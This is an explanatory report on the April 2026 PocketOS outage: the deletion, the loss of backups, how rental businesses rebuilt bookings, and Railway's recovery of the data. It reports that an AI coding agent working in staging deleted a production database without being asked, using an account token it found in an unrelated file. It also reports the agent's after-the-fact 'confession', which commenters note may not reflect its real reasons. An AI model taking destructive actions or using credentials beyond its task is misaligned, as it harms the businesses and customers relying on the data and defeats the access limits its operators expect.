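# The PocketOS outage and data recovery of April 2026

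## PocketOS, its customers and the deletion of 24 April 2026

On Friday 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small American company whose software runs car-rental businesses. The next morning people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the businesses had no record of who they were. By late Saturday PocketOS was running again from a three-month-old backup, but everything recorded since then was missing, and its founder was helping the businesses reconstruct recent bookings by hand. On Sunday evening Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, fully recovered the deleted data from its own copy.

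### One booking, from reservation to keys

Much of what is known about the outage comes from a long account that Jer Crane, PocketOS's founder, posted on X on Saturday 25 April. The web-hosting firm ETC Maryland reproduces it in full. Crane writes that rental businesses use the software for reservations, payments, customer profiles and vehicle assignment, and that some who have subscribed for five years "literally cannot operate their businesses without us". He is describing his own product, but the claim is easy to believe given what the software does. SourceForge, a software directory, has a longer list of functions, detailed enough to follow a booking through the system.

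To illustrate how PocketOS works, suppose that on Monday 20 April a renter reserves a car to collect at nine on Saturday morning. The renter books through a website that PocketOS supplies under the rental business's name. The reservation creates a record of the renter's name and contact details, the dates, the car and the price. PocketOS also synchronises its calendar with outside platforms such as Turo, an online marketplace for hiring cars, so that two people do not book the same car for the same time.

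During the week, the rental business has to confirm that it can hand this person a car. PocketOS automates the identity and insurance checks. It also charges the renter's card and places a deposit hold, which blocks a sum on the card without collecting it. Before releasing the car, the clerk at the counter needs the results of both checks and confirmation that the renter has paid and the hold is in place.

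On Saturday the renter gives a name at the counter. The clerk looks up the reservation, compares the renter with the profile, checks the payment and deposit, and finds the vehicle set aside. The renter signs a digital agreement, and the clerk records the car as out and hands over the keys. Without the reservation, the clerk cannot begin, because they cannot tell whether the person at the counter has booked anything. If the reservation is the only record available, the clerk can start but has to take the renter's word on insurance and payment, or redo every check while a queue forms.

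### The deletion

Software companies usually keep at least two copies of a system. Customers use the production environment, which holds real bookings. Developers try out changes first in a staging environment, so that a mistake affects only test data. Railway's *Environments* explains that changing a service in one environment does not affect the others. Railway's *Isolate Staging from Production for Compliance*, a guide for companies facing security audits, adds that each environment has its own databases, credentials and volumes. A volume, described in Railway's *Using Volumes*, is storage that Railway attaches to a running service to hold data that has to last. A database's files are stored on its volume, so deleting the volume also deletes the database.

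On the Friday afternoon, PocketOS had a coding agent working in staging. A coding agent is a program in which a language model writes code, reads files and runs commands. PocketOS was using Cursor, made by Anysphere, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane's post, the agent ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that a login detail was not the one the system expected, and tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

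To do so, the agent needed access to Railway's API, the interface through which programs send Railway instructions. Access requires a token, a long secret string that works much like a password for whoever holds it. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of PocketOS's services. But it was an account token, the broadest kind in Railway's Public API, which allows any action its owner can take across all of their projects. The agent used it to send a single request to delete the volume, which held the production database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

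Railway's account matches Crane's on the essentials. Abdelwahab confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, and that the token had the maximum access possible. Railway received the request, so it was in a position to know that much. The credential mismatch and the nine seconds come only from Crane. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab explains how an agent working in staging got the identifier of a production volume. This is a real gap, since Railway separates environments to keep the two apart. The separation did not stop the request because the account token was not tied to any single environment.

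Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", root being the administrator account with full control of a computer. Abdelwahab replies that the right scope existed, and lists project tokens, which work in only one environment. Railway's documentation supports Abdelwahab, and a token tied to staging could not have touched production. But this token was for managing domains, and if any of them belonged to live services, it needed access to production anyway. None of the three types of token that users can create in Railway's dashboard can be limited to one type of action, such as managing domains. Crane also says that Railway gave no warning when he created the token, and Abdelwahab concedes that the process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required.

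Some readers of Crane's post blamed PocketOS for giving the agent so much access. Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine. The distinction matters less than he suggests, because an agent that can read a developer's files can use any password or token in them, whether or not anyone meant it to.

When a person deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, the website for managing services, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing it. The person could cancel the deletion during this delay, which is called a soft delete. In April, the API carried out deletion requests immediately, and customers could not undo them.

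### Why the backups went with the database

PocketOS had backups of the volume. Railway lets customers schedule them and, according to its *Backups* page, keeps daily copies for 6 days, weekly copies for 27 and monthly copies for 89. A caveat at the foot of the same page reads, "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." When the agent deleted the volume, the volume-level backups were therefore deleted too. Crane, who quotes the line in his post and calls it "buried", had evidently not taken it in before that Friday.

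A backup is useful only if it survives whatever destroys the original. If a developer releases a faulty update that scrambles yesterday's reservations, the volume and its backups still exist, and the developer can restore the previous day's copy. But if deleting the volume also deletes its backups, the developer can't restore the data from them, however many there were.

Crane's further claim, that such copies protect against none of the failures that matter, is too strong, as the faulty update shows. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide to a widely used database program with sample dates from July 2026, more accurately says that volume backups protect "against data mistakes, not against deleting the volume itself". To guard against deletion of the volume, Railway recommends exporting the contents of the database to a file and keeping that file somewhere else. A copy kept elsewhere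 survives a deletion that the first login permits if a different login controls the copy.

Crane also takes the documentation to mean that the backups were physically stored inside the volume, but its line about wiping does not establish this. Abdelwahab describes a "cascading delete", which removes a thing and everything attached to it, and says that it made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, a weaker claim than that they no longer existed. Either way, on Friday afternoon the most recent backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. Railway also had offsite disaster backups, which it says it keeps for its own emergencies, such as a fire or a failed data centre, whether or not a customer has set up any backups.

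### Recovery point and recovery time

Two measurements describe any recovery of lost data. The recovery point is the moment to which the data is restored, so anything recorded after it is missing. The recovery time is the time from the loss until the service or the data is back.

A hypothetical rental business receives one booking an hour, day and night, and copies its database every night at 2 a.m. If someone deletes the database at 4 p.m. on Friday and the business restores the copy by 7 p.m., the recovery time is three hours. The recovery point is 2 a.m., so 14 hours of data and 14 bookings are missing. If the nightly copy is lost as well and the business restores a 90-day-old copy by 5 p.m., the recovery time falls to one hour. A clerk at the counter on Saturday would hardly notice the faster recovery, but 2,160 bookings would be missing.

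Organisations often set targets for how much recent data they can lose and how long recovery can take. *RPO*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines the recovery point objective as the point in time to which data must be restored after an outage. Ohio State University, citing the same institute, defines the recovery time objective as the longest a system can spend in recovery before the organisation's work suffers. Railway's Postgres guide advises customers to practise a restoration, time it and note the age of the copy they used, because those two figures are their actual recovery time and recovery point.

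PocketOS's interim restoration had a recovery point in January, about three months before the deletion. Crane does not say exactly how long it took, but it was under about 30 hours. The full recovery took roughly two days, from Friday afternoon to Sunday evening. Abdelwahab writes that it brought PocketOS back "with all their data", which would put its recovery point at or very near the deletion, but does not give the hour of that recovery point.

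*An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, Farrant's report for Euronews, describes an outage of more than 30 hours. That is how much time had passed when Crane wrote his post. By then PocketOS was already running on the old backup, but Railway had not yet recovered anything, so the first recovery took less than 30 hours and the second took more.

### The dates

Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, a report for ABC News, supplies most of the dates after Saturday.

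| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 24 April | In the afternoon the agent deletes the volume. Within ten minutes Crane alerts Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X. |
| Saturday 25 April | Rental businesses open without recent records. By the time Crane publishes his account, more than 30 hours after the deletion, PocketOS is running on the three-month-old backup. |
| Sunday 26 April | Railway recovers the deleted database. Crane announces the news on X. |
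| Monday 27 April | Cooper writes on X that Railway has been working on a product called "Guardrails" and promises more the next day. |
| Tuesday 28 April | Railway publishes Abdelwahab's post. Crane gives ABC News an interview. |
| Wednesday 29 April | Cooper tells ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact. |

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April. Crane wrote on Saturday that it had happened "yesterday afternoon", and the *PocketOS* page of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, gives the same date. Several reports put the deletion on 25 April. ETC Maryland gives that date in its introduction to Crane's text, and Leib calls Sunday "the day after the initial incident". Both mistook the date of Crane's post for the date of the deletion.

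Sources also differ by a day on the full recovery. Leib places Crane's announcement on Sunday, Farrant says he confirmed the recovery on Monday, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) shows the announcement dated Monday, 27 April. Time zones probably explain the difference, since a message sent on Sunday evening in the United States carries Monday's date in Europe.

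## The founder's account of the outage at rental counters

Crane wrote his account after the interim restoration but before the full recovery. He had spent that Saturday helping the rental businesses with the problem he described, so his post is the closest available record of the day. It also describes some losses as permanent, but Railway reversed them the next evening.

Crane's post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, has four short paragraphs on the rental businesses and gives far more space to the faults he finds in Cursor and Railway. Nearly every later description of what happened at the counters comes from those four paragraphs.

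### What Crane reported

Crane writes that reservations made in the last three months and new customer signups were gone, while renters were "physically arriving" at counters that had no record of them. He says all of the businesses were doing emergency manual work.

Crane uses "customers" both for the rental businesses that subscribe to PocketOS and for the renters who hire cars from them, sometimes in the same sentence. The lost "new customer signups" could therefore be new renters' profiles, new rental businesses' accounts, or both. Both were probably missing, since a three-month-old copy of the database would contain neither.

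Some of the affected businesses had subscribed for five years, and others had joined within the last 90 days. The interim restoration gave a five-year subscriber back its vehicles, its prices and nearly five years of history, with the last three months missing. A business that had joined in March got nothing back, because it was not in the backup. Crane says such businesses were still in the records of Stripe, the payment company, and "still being billed", but no longer had accounts in the restored database.

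Three months before the deletion was 24 January, exactly 90 days earlier, so the businesses "under 90 days" were roughly those missing from the backup. Crane gives no date for the backup, so it may or may not have included a business that signed up in late January.

Near the end of the post, Crane writes that "customers are operational, with significant data gaps". That is plausible for a five-year subscriber, but it doesn't fit the businesses whose accounts were missing, since they had no data at all. Either PocketOS created new accounts for these businesses by hand on Saturday, or they were not running on PocketOS, and Crane does not say which. He expected the mismatch with Stripe to take weeks to clean up, but he wrote that before the full recovery, which should have restored the missing accounts.

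### From a missing record to a blocked handover

Crane does not describe any specific handover, so readers can only infer how the missing records affected rental counters from what PocketOS normally does there.

In the earlier example, a renter booked on Monday 20 April to collect a car at nine on Saturday, so January's backup did not contain the reservation. Crane does not give the hour when PocketOS completed the interim restoration, so it is unclear what the clerk saw at nine. If the system was still down, the page would not load, and the clerk at least knew that something was wrong. If January's data was already back, the clerk could log in and search for the renter's name but would find nothing, just as if the renter had never booked. Crane's remark that the last three months of reservations were gone fits the second case better, because a system that was still down would have hidden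 the older ones too. But he wrote it after the restoration, so it may describe Saturday evening rather than Saturday morning.

The renter's name is the easiest thing to establish, because the clerk can read it on their driving licence. But the licence does not show whether the renter has a booking, or whether they passed the identity and insurance checks during the week. The clerk can repeat the checks only if the business has a way to do them without PocketOS.

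The dates and the price are probably in a confirmation email on the renter's phone. The clerk can read the email but has nothing to compare it with, so the clerk wouldn't notice a later change or cancellation.

Payment is more awkward. If the business charged the renter's card on Wednesday, the payment company has a record of the charge, but a clerk with customers waiting may have no login to look it up. Without that record, the clerk risks charging the renter twice or handing over the rental without payment. The deposit raises the same problem, because a second hold would block more of the renter's money.

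The vehicle assignment is probably the hardest detail to replace, because it was stored in PocketOS and a confirmation may promise only a type of car. January's data would also show cars as free that the business had since promised to other people, and it might list cars that the business had since sold. A clerk who gives the nine o'clock renter a car that looks free could leave the eleven o'clock renter without one, even if the second renter's paperwork is in order.

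Older bookings were in the backup, but with their details as they stood in January. If a renter had booked in December to collect a car on the same Saturday, and in March had moved the collection to Sunday, the clerk would find a reservation that looked complete but showed the wrong day.

Customers were presumably also returning cars that weekend. Crane lists vehicle tracking among PocketOS's functions, so the businesses may have lost their record of which cars were out, who had them and when they were due. He doesn't mention returns or Friday evening, when the database was already gone and counters may well have been open.

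Crane reports missing records and a great deal of manual work, so delays at the counter are close to certain on his account. He does not report that any business turned a renter away, though some may have. A small operator with the right car on the lot could have trusted a renter who had a confirmation email and handed over the keys. A business that insisted on its usual checks would have had to redo them first.

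### How much weight one witness can bear

Crane knew firsthand what was in his database and how he spent Saturday. He does not claim to have been at a rental counter, so he presumably learned of the arriving renters from the businesses that contacted him.

He also had a reason to emphasize the harm. He writes that he had contacted lawyers and was documenting everything, and serious harm to his customers would strengthen any claim against his vendors. But the account also embarrasses him, because it told the small businesses that were his current and potential customers that he had lost three months of customer records and had no newer backup he could restore. The post had more than 6.8 million views within days, according to Leib, and his own customers could have contradicted it. He therefore seems unlikely to have invented the missing reservations, though his sweeping phrases, such as "every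 single one of them", deserve less trust.

Crane's post contradicts itself at least once. He writes that he alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, publicly on X, and quotes Cooper's reply, "Oh my. That 1000% shouldn't be possible." He later complains that Cooper has not personally responded in public. The contradiction doesn't concern the rental counters, but it is a reason not to rely on the post's exact wording.

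Another reason is that Crane may not have chosen all of the words. On Sunday he submitted the post to Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, under the username jeremyccrane. In the thread, *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below*, several readers guessed that a language model had written the post. One found it darkly comical to use a language model to write up a language model's mistake. Crane answered that "the irony is not lost on us", which comes close to an admission. If a model drafted the text, an imprecise phrase like "the entire day" may be the model's. The detail about the businesses that Stripe kept billing is much more specific, so it is more likely to be Crane's own.

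The agent's "confession" is the most widely quoted part of the post and its weakest evidence. After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done this, and it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Several commenters pointed out that a language model asked for a reason will generate a plausible one, whether or not that reason led to the action.

The thread suggests how an agent working in staging could have destroyed live data. One commenter's summary said that the agent chose to delete a staging volume and that the production database was deleted too. Crane replied, "Bingo." Another commenter inferred that the two databases shared a volume, which would explain why the agent did not need to find a separate production volume. But the summary was long and mostly about the token, so Crane's one-word reply is weak evidence for any particular part of it.

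No rental business or renter seems to have described that Saturday in public. Leib interviewed Crane and obtained a statement from Cooper, but quotes no rental business. The Hacker News thread had about 400 comments within hours, and no commenter speaks as a PocketOS customer. Crane does not name the affected businesses, and he does not say how many businesses or renters were affected or how much money his company or the businesses lost. Claims that the outage hit thousands of businesses have no known source.

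Reports by organisations that never spoke to a rental business can appear to confirm Crane's account. One example is *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that keeps a database of AI incidents. Its summary, which the OECD labels as AI-generated, describes "operational chaos" for the platform and its customers. The report cites no witness of its own and adds nothing to Crane's account.

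### The notice on PocketOS's website

PocketOS also posted a service notice on its website, which a Hacker News user called robertkarl copied into jeremyccrane's thread on Sunday. PocketOS told visitors that it was having a major outage "caused by an infrastructure incident at one of our service providers". It was working with the provider's team on recovery and promised another update "by 10:00a pst". The quoted text has no date, so PocketOS could have posted it at any time between Friday and Sunday.

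robertkarl wrote, "This is wrong," because PocketOS's own tooling had started the outage. Crane answered several other people in the discussion but did not reply to this comment in the thread's first hours.

robertkarl is right about the cause. Readers would take an infrastructure incident at a provider to mean a problem such as a failed disk or a network fault, and would expect the provider's other customers to be affected too. Here Railway's systems carried out a request that PocketOS's agent had sent with PocketOS's token. Cooper called the cause a "rogue customer AI" in his statement to ABC News. The notice is partly defensible because Railway's design let one request delete both the database and its volume-level backups. But by then Crane had given a fuller explanation on X that mentioned the agent in its first lines, so on Sunday PocketOS had two public explanations that did not match.

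The text that robertkarl quoted also doesn't mention missing records, an omission that probably mattered more to rental businesses. A business told only of an outage would sensibly wait for the system to return, but one missing three months of bookings should start searching its email before the next renter arrives. Crane was in direct contact with the businesses on Saturday, so most of them presumably knew about the missing records, but any that relied on the notice would not have.

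The notice also described the outage as ongoing on Sunday, although Crane had written on Saturday that his customers were operational. PocketOS may have left an old notice up, or it may have considered running with three months of data missing to be a major outage, which would be reasonable.

### What "30+ hours" measures

Crane's "30+ hours" is the time from the deletion to when he wrote his post, not the length of the outage. His subtitle made the figure easy to misread by calling the post "a 30-hour timeline" of how his vendors "took down a small business", and reporters took 30 hours as the outage's duration. Leib writes of chaos "for 30 hours". *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a report in the technology trade publication Computing, refers to a "30-hour outage", as does the OECD. The Guardian's figure of "more than two days" fits the time from the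 deletion to the full recovery on Sunday evening.

Crane gives no clock times, but the time of the deletion can be estimated from his posts on X, because each post's ID number includes its creation time. A commenter on Hacker News linked to a Friday post in which Crane says what kind of token the agent had used. He created that post at 1:46 p.m. Eastern time, so the agent had deleted the volume by then. Crane says the deletion happened in the afternoon, which would mean between noon and 1:46 p.m. if he was using Eastern time. The website notice used Pacific time, but the deletion happened before 10:46 a.m. in that time zone.

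The table assumes that the agent deleted the volume at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday.

| From the deletion until | Time elapsed | Eastern time |
|---|---|---|
| Crane alerts Cooper on X | Under 10 minutes, according to Crane | By 1:10 p.m. Friday (follows from the assumed start) |
| Rental counters open on Saturday | 19 hours | 8 a.m. Saturday (assumed) |
| PocketOS completes the interim restoration | Unknown, but less than the time to Crane's post | Unknown |
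| Crane writes "30+ hours" | At least 30 hours, according to Crane | 7 p.m. Saturday or later (follows from the assumed start) |
| Railway completes the full recovery | 55 hours | 8 p.m. Sunday (assumed) |

The last row is the least certain because the sources place Crane's announcement on Sunday evening in the United States but don't give the hour. Any time after 6 p.m. gives more than 50 hours.

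Crane's own figure of "30+ hours" is also doubtful. A thread on the FreeBSD operating system's forum, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives the address of his long post on X. The number in that address corresponds to 2:14 p.m. Eastern time on Saturday, about 25 hours after the assumed deletion, or a little over 26 if the deletion happened as early as noon. Perhaps X assigned the number when Crane began a draft and he finished it in the evening, which would fit his remark that he spent the entire day helping customers. Otherwise, his figure was too high by about four hours or more, and the interim restoration came that much sooner.

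Elapsed time is a poor measure of the disruption to a rental business because it includes the nights. Suppose a counter is open from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. every day. On the table's assumptions, it was open for 5 hours on Friday after the deletion and 10 hours each on Saturday and Sunday, a total of 25 hours without recent records. If PocketOS completed the interim restoration at noon on Saturday, the clerks worked for 9 of those hours with no system and 16 with January's data. If it finished at 5 p.m., they worked for 14 hours with no system and 11 with January's data.

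## Rebuilding bookings from an old backup, payments, calendars and emails

Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that he and the rental businesses worked from Stripe payment histories, calendar integrations and confirmation emails to fill in the three months still missing after the interim restoration. He doesn't describe the method or say how many bookings they rebuilt, so the best guide to what they could recover is the information those sources normally hold.

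### What January's data brought back

The agent deleted PocketOS's database but not the program that uses it. A database backup contains tables, such as those for reservations and vehicles, and their records. Loading the January backup gave the program tables to read and write again, so PocketOS could resume service without starting from an empty database.

The restored tables also had their January layout. If PocketOS's developers had added a column in March, say for a second driver, the April program would refer to a column missing from the restored table. Developers normally keep the scripts that make such changes and can run them again. Crane mentions no such problem.

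The records themselves were a bigger problem. Those missing altogether were the easiest to notice, because a search found nothing.

Records changed since January were there but outdated. A business that had raised its weekend prices in March would quote January's prices again, and a clerk who chose a new password in February would need the old one to log in.

Restoring January's data brought back records that people had since cancelled or deleted. Suppose a renter booked in December for the last week of April, then cancelled in March and got a refund. The restored data would show the booking as live, and a car would be held for it. An employee who left in February could log in again, and a renter who had asked the business to erase their details would be back on file. If PocketOS automatically sends reminders or charges cards before a collection, it could do so for cancelled bookings. A careful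 operator would switch off these jobs before loading an old copy. Crane doesn't say whether PocketOS did.

Outside records make some of these errors easier to detect than others. A Stripe payment with no matching reservation points to a missing booking, and a calendar entry whose dates differ from the reservation's points to an outdated reservation. A cancelled booking is harder to detect because its only trace may be a missing calendar entry, which can have other causes. A Stripe refund is much better evidence of a cancellation, but there will be none if the renter had not paid in advance.

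### What Stripe, calendars and emails hold

Stripe's record of a charge includes the amount, the currency, the time, the last four digits of the card and any refund. It usually has the cardholder's name and often an email address. It also shows whether the money was taken or only held, which matters for deposits.

Stripe has no built-in field for the day a renter collects a car. A software company can attach its own labels to a payment, such as a booking number or collection date, which would make rebuilding bookings far easier, but it is unknown whether PocketOS did this. After Stripe processes a charge, the application still has to record the purchase in its own database and send a confirmation email (freeCodeCamp, 2026). Stripe's payment records therefore survived the deletion, but many of the booking details were in the database that the agent deleted.

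Calendars are more useful than Stripe for recovering collection and return times. Most calendar services can exchange events in a common format called iCalendar. Each event has a start, an identifier and usually an end, and can also have a title, a description, a location and the time of its last change. The start and end would normally be the collection and return. The title might be the renter's name and the type of car, or just "Booked", which is enough for a calendar used only to prevent double bookings.

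Crane does not name the calendars or say which way data flowed between them and PocketOS. Some integrations copy changes automatically. If this one treated PocketOS's database as the master copy, it might have deleted April events that had no matching reservation in January's data. The businesses would then have lost one of their best sources for rebuilding bookings. Saving a copy of every calendar before reconnecting the old database avoids this. Some services also keep deleted events temporarily, as Google Calendar does in a bin for about 30 days.

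The confirmation email is the only one of the three sources written to describe the whole booking. It normally gives the renter's name, the dates, the type of car and the price as they stood when it was sent. A copy may be hard to find. The renter has one, but the rental business has one only if PocketOS also sent it there, and an email delivery service may keep a log of addresses and times without the text.

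The table compares what the three sources normally hold.

| Booking detail | Stripe | Calendar | Confirmation email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renter's name | The cardholder's name, which may be someone else's | Only if the title or description includes it | Yes |
| Collection and return times | No, unless the software attached them | Yes | Yes, as of the day of sending |
| Car | No, unless the software attached it | Sometimes | Usually the type, not the individual car |
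| Price | The amount charged | No | Yes |
| Payment and deposit | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| Later changes | Refunds and extra charges only | Usually the latest version | Only if the software sent a new email |
| Identity and insurance checks | No | No | Rarely |

Some bookings are harder to rebuild because they left fewer records. A renter who booked by phone and planned to pay at the counter might appear only in the calendar. A Turo booking is easier to rebuild because Turo takes the payment and keeps its own record of the trip, which the rental business can look up.

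The order of the work matters too. Stripe lists payments by payment date, and an inbox lists emails by arrival date. Only the calendar lists bookings by collection date, which is what a clerk needs on a Saturday morning. Suppose a business accepts 12 bookings and hands over 12 cars every day. Rebuilding 90 days of bookings, 1,080 in all, would take 180 hours at ten minutes each. But only 24 renters are due to collect cars that weekend, and one person starting from the calendar could rebuild their bookings in four hours. Bookings for cars already on the road would come next, then those for future collections. Finished rentals could wait until someone needed them for the accounts.

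### One invented booking, rebuilt

The following booking is invented. On Monday 20 April, Dana Reyes reserves a compact car from 9 a.m. on Saturday to 9 a.m. on Tuesday, at $80 a day. PocketOS emails her a confirmation for $240 with the booking number 5112. On Wednesday, the rental business charges the $240 and places a $300 deposit hold, both on her husband Martin's card. She passes the identity check the same day. On Thursday, she phones to move the pickup to 11 a.m. and ask for a child seat. The clerk changes the time in PocketOS and types the child seat into a note. PocketOS updates the calendar but does not send a new email. On Friday morning, the clerk assigns her a silver Toyota, and a few hours later the agent deletes the database.

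On Saturday the clerk starts with the calendar and finds an entry titled "Reyes, compact", from eleven on Saturday to nine on Tuesday. It was last changed on Thursday afternoon. The business's inbox has a copy of Monday's confirmation. Stripe has a $240 payment and an uncollected $300 hold, both from Wednesday, under the name Martin Reyes but with Dana's email address.

The clerk now has to decide whether the payment, confirmation and calendar entry belong to the same booking. The amount is weak evidence because every three-day compact rental costs $240. The surname is stronger evidence, but the first names differ. The payment and confirmation have the same email address, which is enough to match them. The calendar entry has no email address, so the clerk matches it by surname, date and type of car. That is enough to identify the Reyes booking, but it might not be if two customers were called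 Smith.

The email gives the collection time as nine, and the calendar gives it as eleven. Eleven is more likely to be right because the calendar entry last changed on Thursday, three days after PocketOS sent the email, though that change could have been to the title. The clerk should phone Reyes. If she doesn't answer, it is safer to have the car ready at nine, provided there is a spare compact then. The car would stand idle for two hours if she came at eleven, but she wouldn't have to wait if she came at nine.

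The price is easier to confirm because Stripe shows one payment of $240, the amount in the email, with no refund or extra charge. The clerk can enter the booking as paid, with the deposit in place, and does not need to charge the card again.

The calendar, Stripe and the email don't include the result of the identity check, so the clerk has to repeat it unless the company that ran it can supply a copy. The record of the silver Toyota is also lost, but any free compact will do if the clerk has not promised it to someone else. The child seat is the worst loss because nothing in the three sources would prompt the clerk to ask about it. Unless Reyes mentioned it on the phone, nobody would have fitted one before Reyes reached the counter.

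If PocketOS numbers its bookings in order and January's data ended at 4200, the next reservation after the interim restoration would be 4201, a number that a renter from January already had in a confirmation email. A clerk who searched by that number might then open the wrong renter's booking. PocketOS could avoid this by starting again from a much higher number, and many systems use random identifiers that do not repeat.

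### The Stripe mismatch

PocketOS used Stripe to process renters' payments, which is why Crane could use Stripe's payment history to rebuild bookings. PocketOS also used Stripe to collect rental businesses' subscription fees, and the mismatch Crane describes concerns those fees.

A hypothetical rental business subscribes to PocketOS on 10 March for $200 a month. Stripe creates a customer record with its own identifier and a subscription that charges the business's card on the tenth of each month. PocketOS creates an account in its database and stores Stripe's customer identifier with it. Stripe then keeps charging the card without checking whether the PocketOS account still exists.

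The January data had no such account, so the business could not log in, and PocketOS's software had no record linking it to the payments. Stripe would still charge another $200 on 10 May unless someone intervened. Crane reported this mismatch between Stripe's billing and the January data.

To repair one account, PocketOS would have to find the subscription in Stripe, recreate the account and store the existing identifier with it. Asking the business to sign up again would be quicker, but Stripe could then create a second subscription and charge the business twice. PocketOS would also have to decide whether to refund the days without service. It could pause the charges in Stripe until the account was repaired.

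The opposite mismatch could also occur, though Crane does not mention it. A rental business that cancelled in February would still have an active account in January's data but no subscription in Stripe, so it could use the software without paying. One that moved to a more expensive plan in March would be paying the new price for the old plan.

Crane expected the clean-up to take "weeks". That seems long for replacing the missing accounts alone, since a small company probably gained few subscribers in 90 days, and creating an account and linking it to Stripe takes minutes. But the rental businesses also needed the missing records of their cars, prices and bookings. Crane may have included that work in his estimate, or he may have been guessing. The full recovery on Sunday evening made the estimate obsolete, although PocketOS may still have had to remove duplicates of any accounts it had created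 by hand.

### Whose backup it was

News reports differ on where the three-month-old backup came from. The Guardian says PocketOS kept it offsite. Decrypt, a technology and cryptocurrency news site, says Railway recovered it.

Decrypt's version is hard to reconcile with Crane's post. Crane calls the copy "our most recent recoverable backup" and writes that "we have restored" from it. In the same post, he complains that Railway still cannot tell him whether it can recover anything. He is unlikely to have written that if Railway had just given him three-month-old data.

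Decrypt has probably merged two recoveries. Railway did recover a PocketOS database that weekend, but on Sunday and from a different copy, not the three-month-old one. Crane was furious with Railway and might have left out any help it gave with the three-month-old copy, but Railway had good reason to mention such help. Abdelwahab never mentions that copy, and neither does Cooper in the statement that Leib quotes.

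The word "offsite" may have added to the confusion, because Abdelwahab uses it for Railway's disaster backups and the Guardian uses it for the old copy that PocketOS restored first.

The backup was probably not one of Railway's volume-level backups, because the deletion had made that volume's backups unavailable to PocketOS. Railway also made its monthly copies every 30 days and kept each for 89 days, so a customer on that schedule with an 80-day-old copy would also have had copies 50 and 20 days old, and would have restored the newest.

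An old copy could also have survived on Railway as a detached volume. When a customer restores a volume backup, Railway attaches a new volume to the service and keeps the previous one, detached. If PocketOS had restored a backup in January and never deleted the previous volume, that volume would still have held January's data, and deleting the live volume would not have affected it. No source reports that this happened, but the possibility shows that a copy can belong to PocketOS without being offsite.

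A commenter in jeremyccrane's thread also called the backup offsite, and ETC Maryland treats it as PocketOS's own, but neither offers evidence beyond Crane's post. Crane replied to many comments that Sunday but didn't say where the copy came from. He wrote that PocketOS had "trusted the backups of a heavily used infrastructure company". If the copy was PocketOS's own, that would explain why it was so old.

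PocketOS therefore very probably owned the three-month-old backup. Its location is less certain. The backup was still usable after the deletion, so it was not on the deleted volume, but only the Guardian's report places it outside Railway.

### "Significant data gaps"

Crane wrote on Saturday 25 April that his customers were operating "with significant data gaps". He was describing the interim restoration. Railway completed the full recovery the next evening, so the phrase was accurate for about a day, but reporters kept using it or similar wording for more than a week.

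The OECD's entry, dated 27 April, lists "significant data loss" among the incident's effects, and its summary does not mention a recovery. On 30 April, two days after Railway published Abdelwahab's post, *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (Ticong, 2026) reported that PocketOS had restored the old backup, "leaving a major data gap", and was rebuilding records from payments, calendars and emails. The article leaves out the full recovery, although it mentions that Replit, another software company, restored a customer's data after a similar deletion in 2025. It also refers to "weeks of cleanup" in general, whereas Crane gave that estimate only for the Stripe mismatch.

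*AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) is more confusing because it includes both recoveries without separating them. Chandler wrote on 4 May that PocketOS ultimately had to recover from the three-month-old backup and that its customers still faced "significant" gaps afterwards. A few paragraphs later, he quotes a Railway employee who says the company has "restored the users data". A reader could easily conclude that Railway had restored the old backup and that three months of bookings were permanently lost. Chandler's only source for the gaps is Crane's post from nine days earlier.

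Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also quotes Crane as still "rebuilding what we can", but follows the quotation with Railway's statement that it had restored the data. Live Science added Railway's comments after publication, according to an editor's note.

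## Railway's account of how the full database was recovered

On Sunday evening Railway restored the database that the agent had deleted on Friday, including the three months of records missing from PocketOS's old backup. Abdelwahab described the recovery on Tuesday, in a few paragraphs of a post mostly about making Railway safer for AI agents. He explains fairly clearly why the data disappeared so quickly, but says little about which copy Railway used or how recent it was, and nothing about why PocketOS waited two days for the recovery.

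### How a copy survived the deletion

The agent's request was a mutation, an API request that changes something. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's API had always run a mutation as soon as the caller proved its identity, because customers' automated scripts relied on this. Apart from the token, the request contained only the command to delete a volume and the volume's identifier. The agent sent it to what he calls a "legacy" endpoint, an older part of the API without the delay Railway had built into its dashboard.

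In an earlier post about Railway's code, Abdelwahab describes a function that deletes volumes. It schedules the deletion for later only if a setting called delayDeletion is on and the function also receives details such as the user and the change being made. Otherwise, it deletes the volume immediately. He does not say whether the agent's request reached this function, but a request with only a volume identifier would plausibly have caused an immediate deletion.

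Railway gave a customer the same explanation within days of the outage. The customer, sungkhum, asked about Crane's post in the Railway support forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* Someone called Brody, apparently a member of staff, replied that dashboard deletions already had a grace period but this mutation did not. Railway had since added one.

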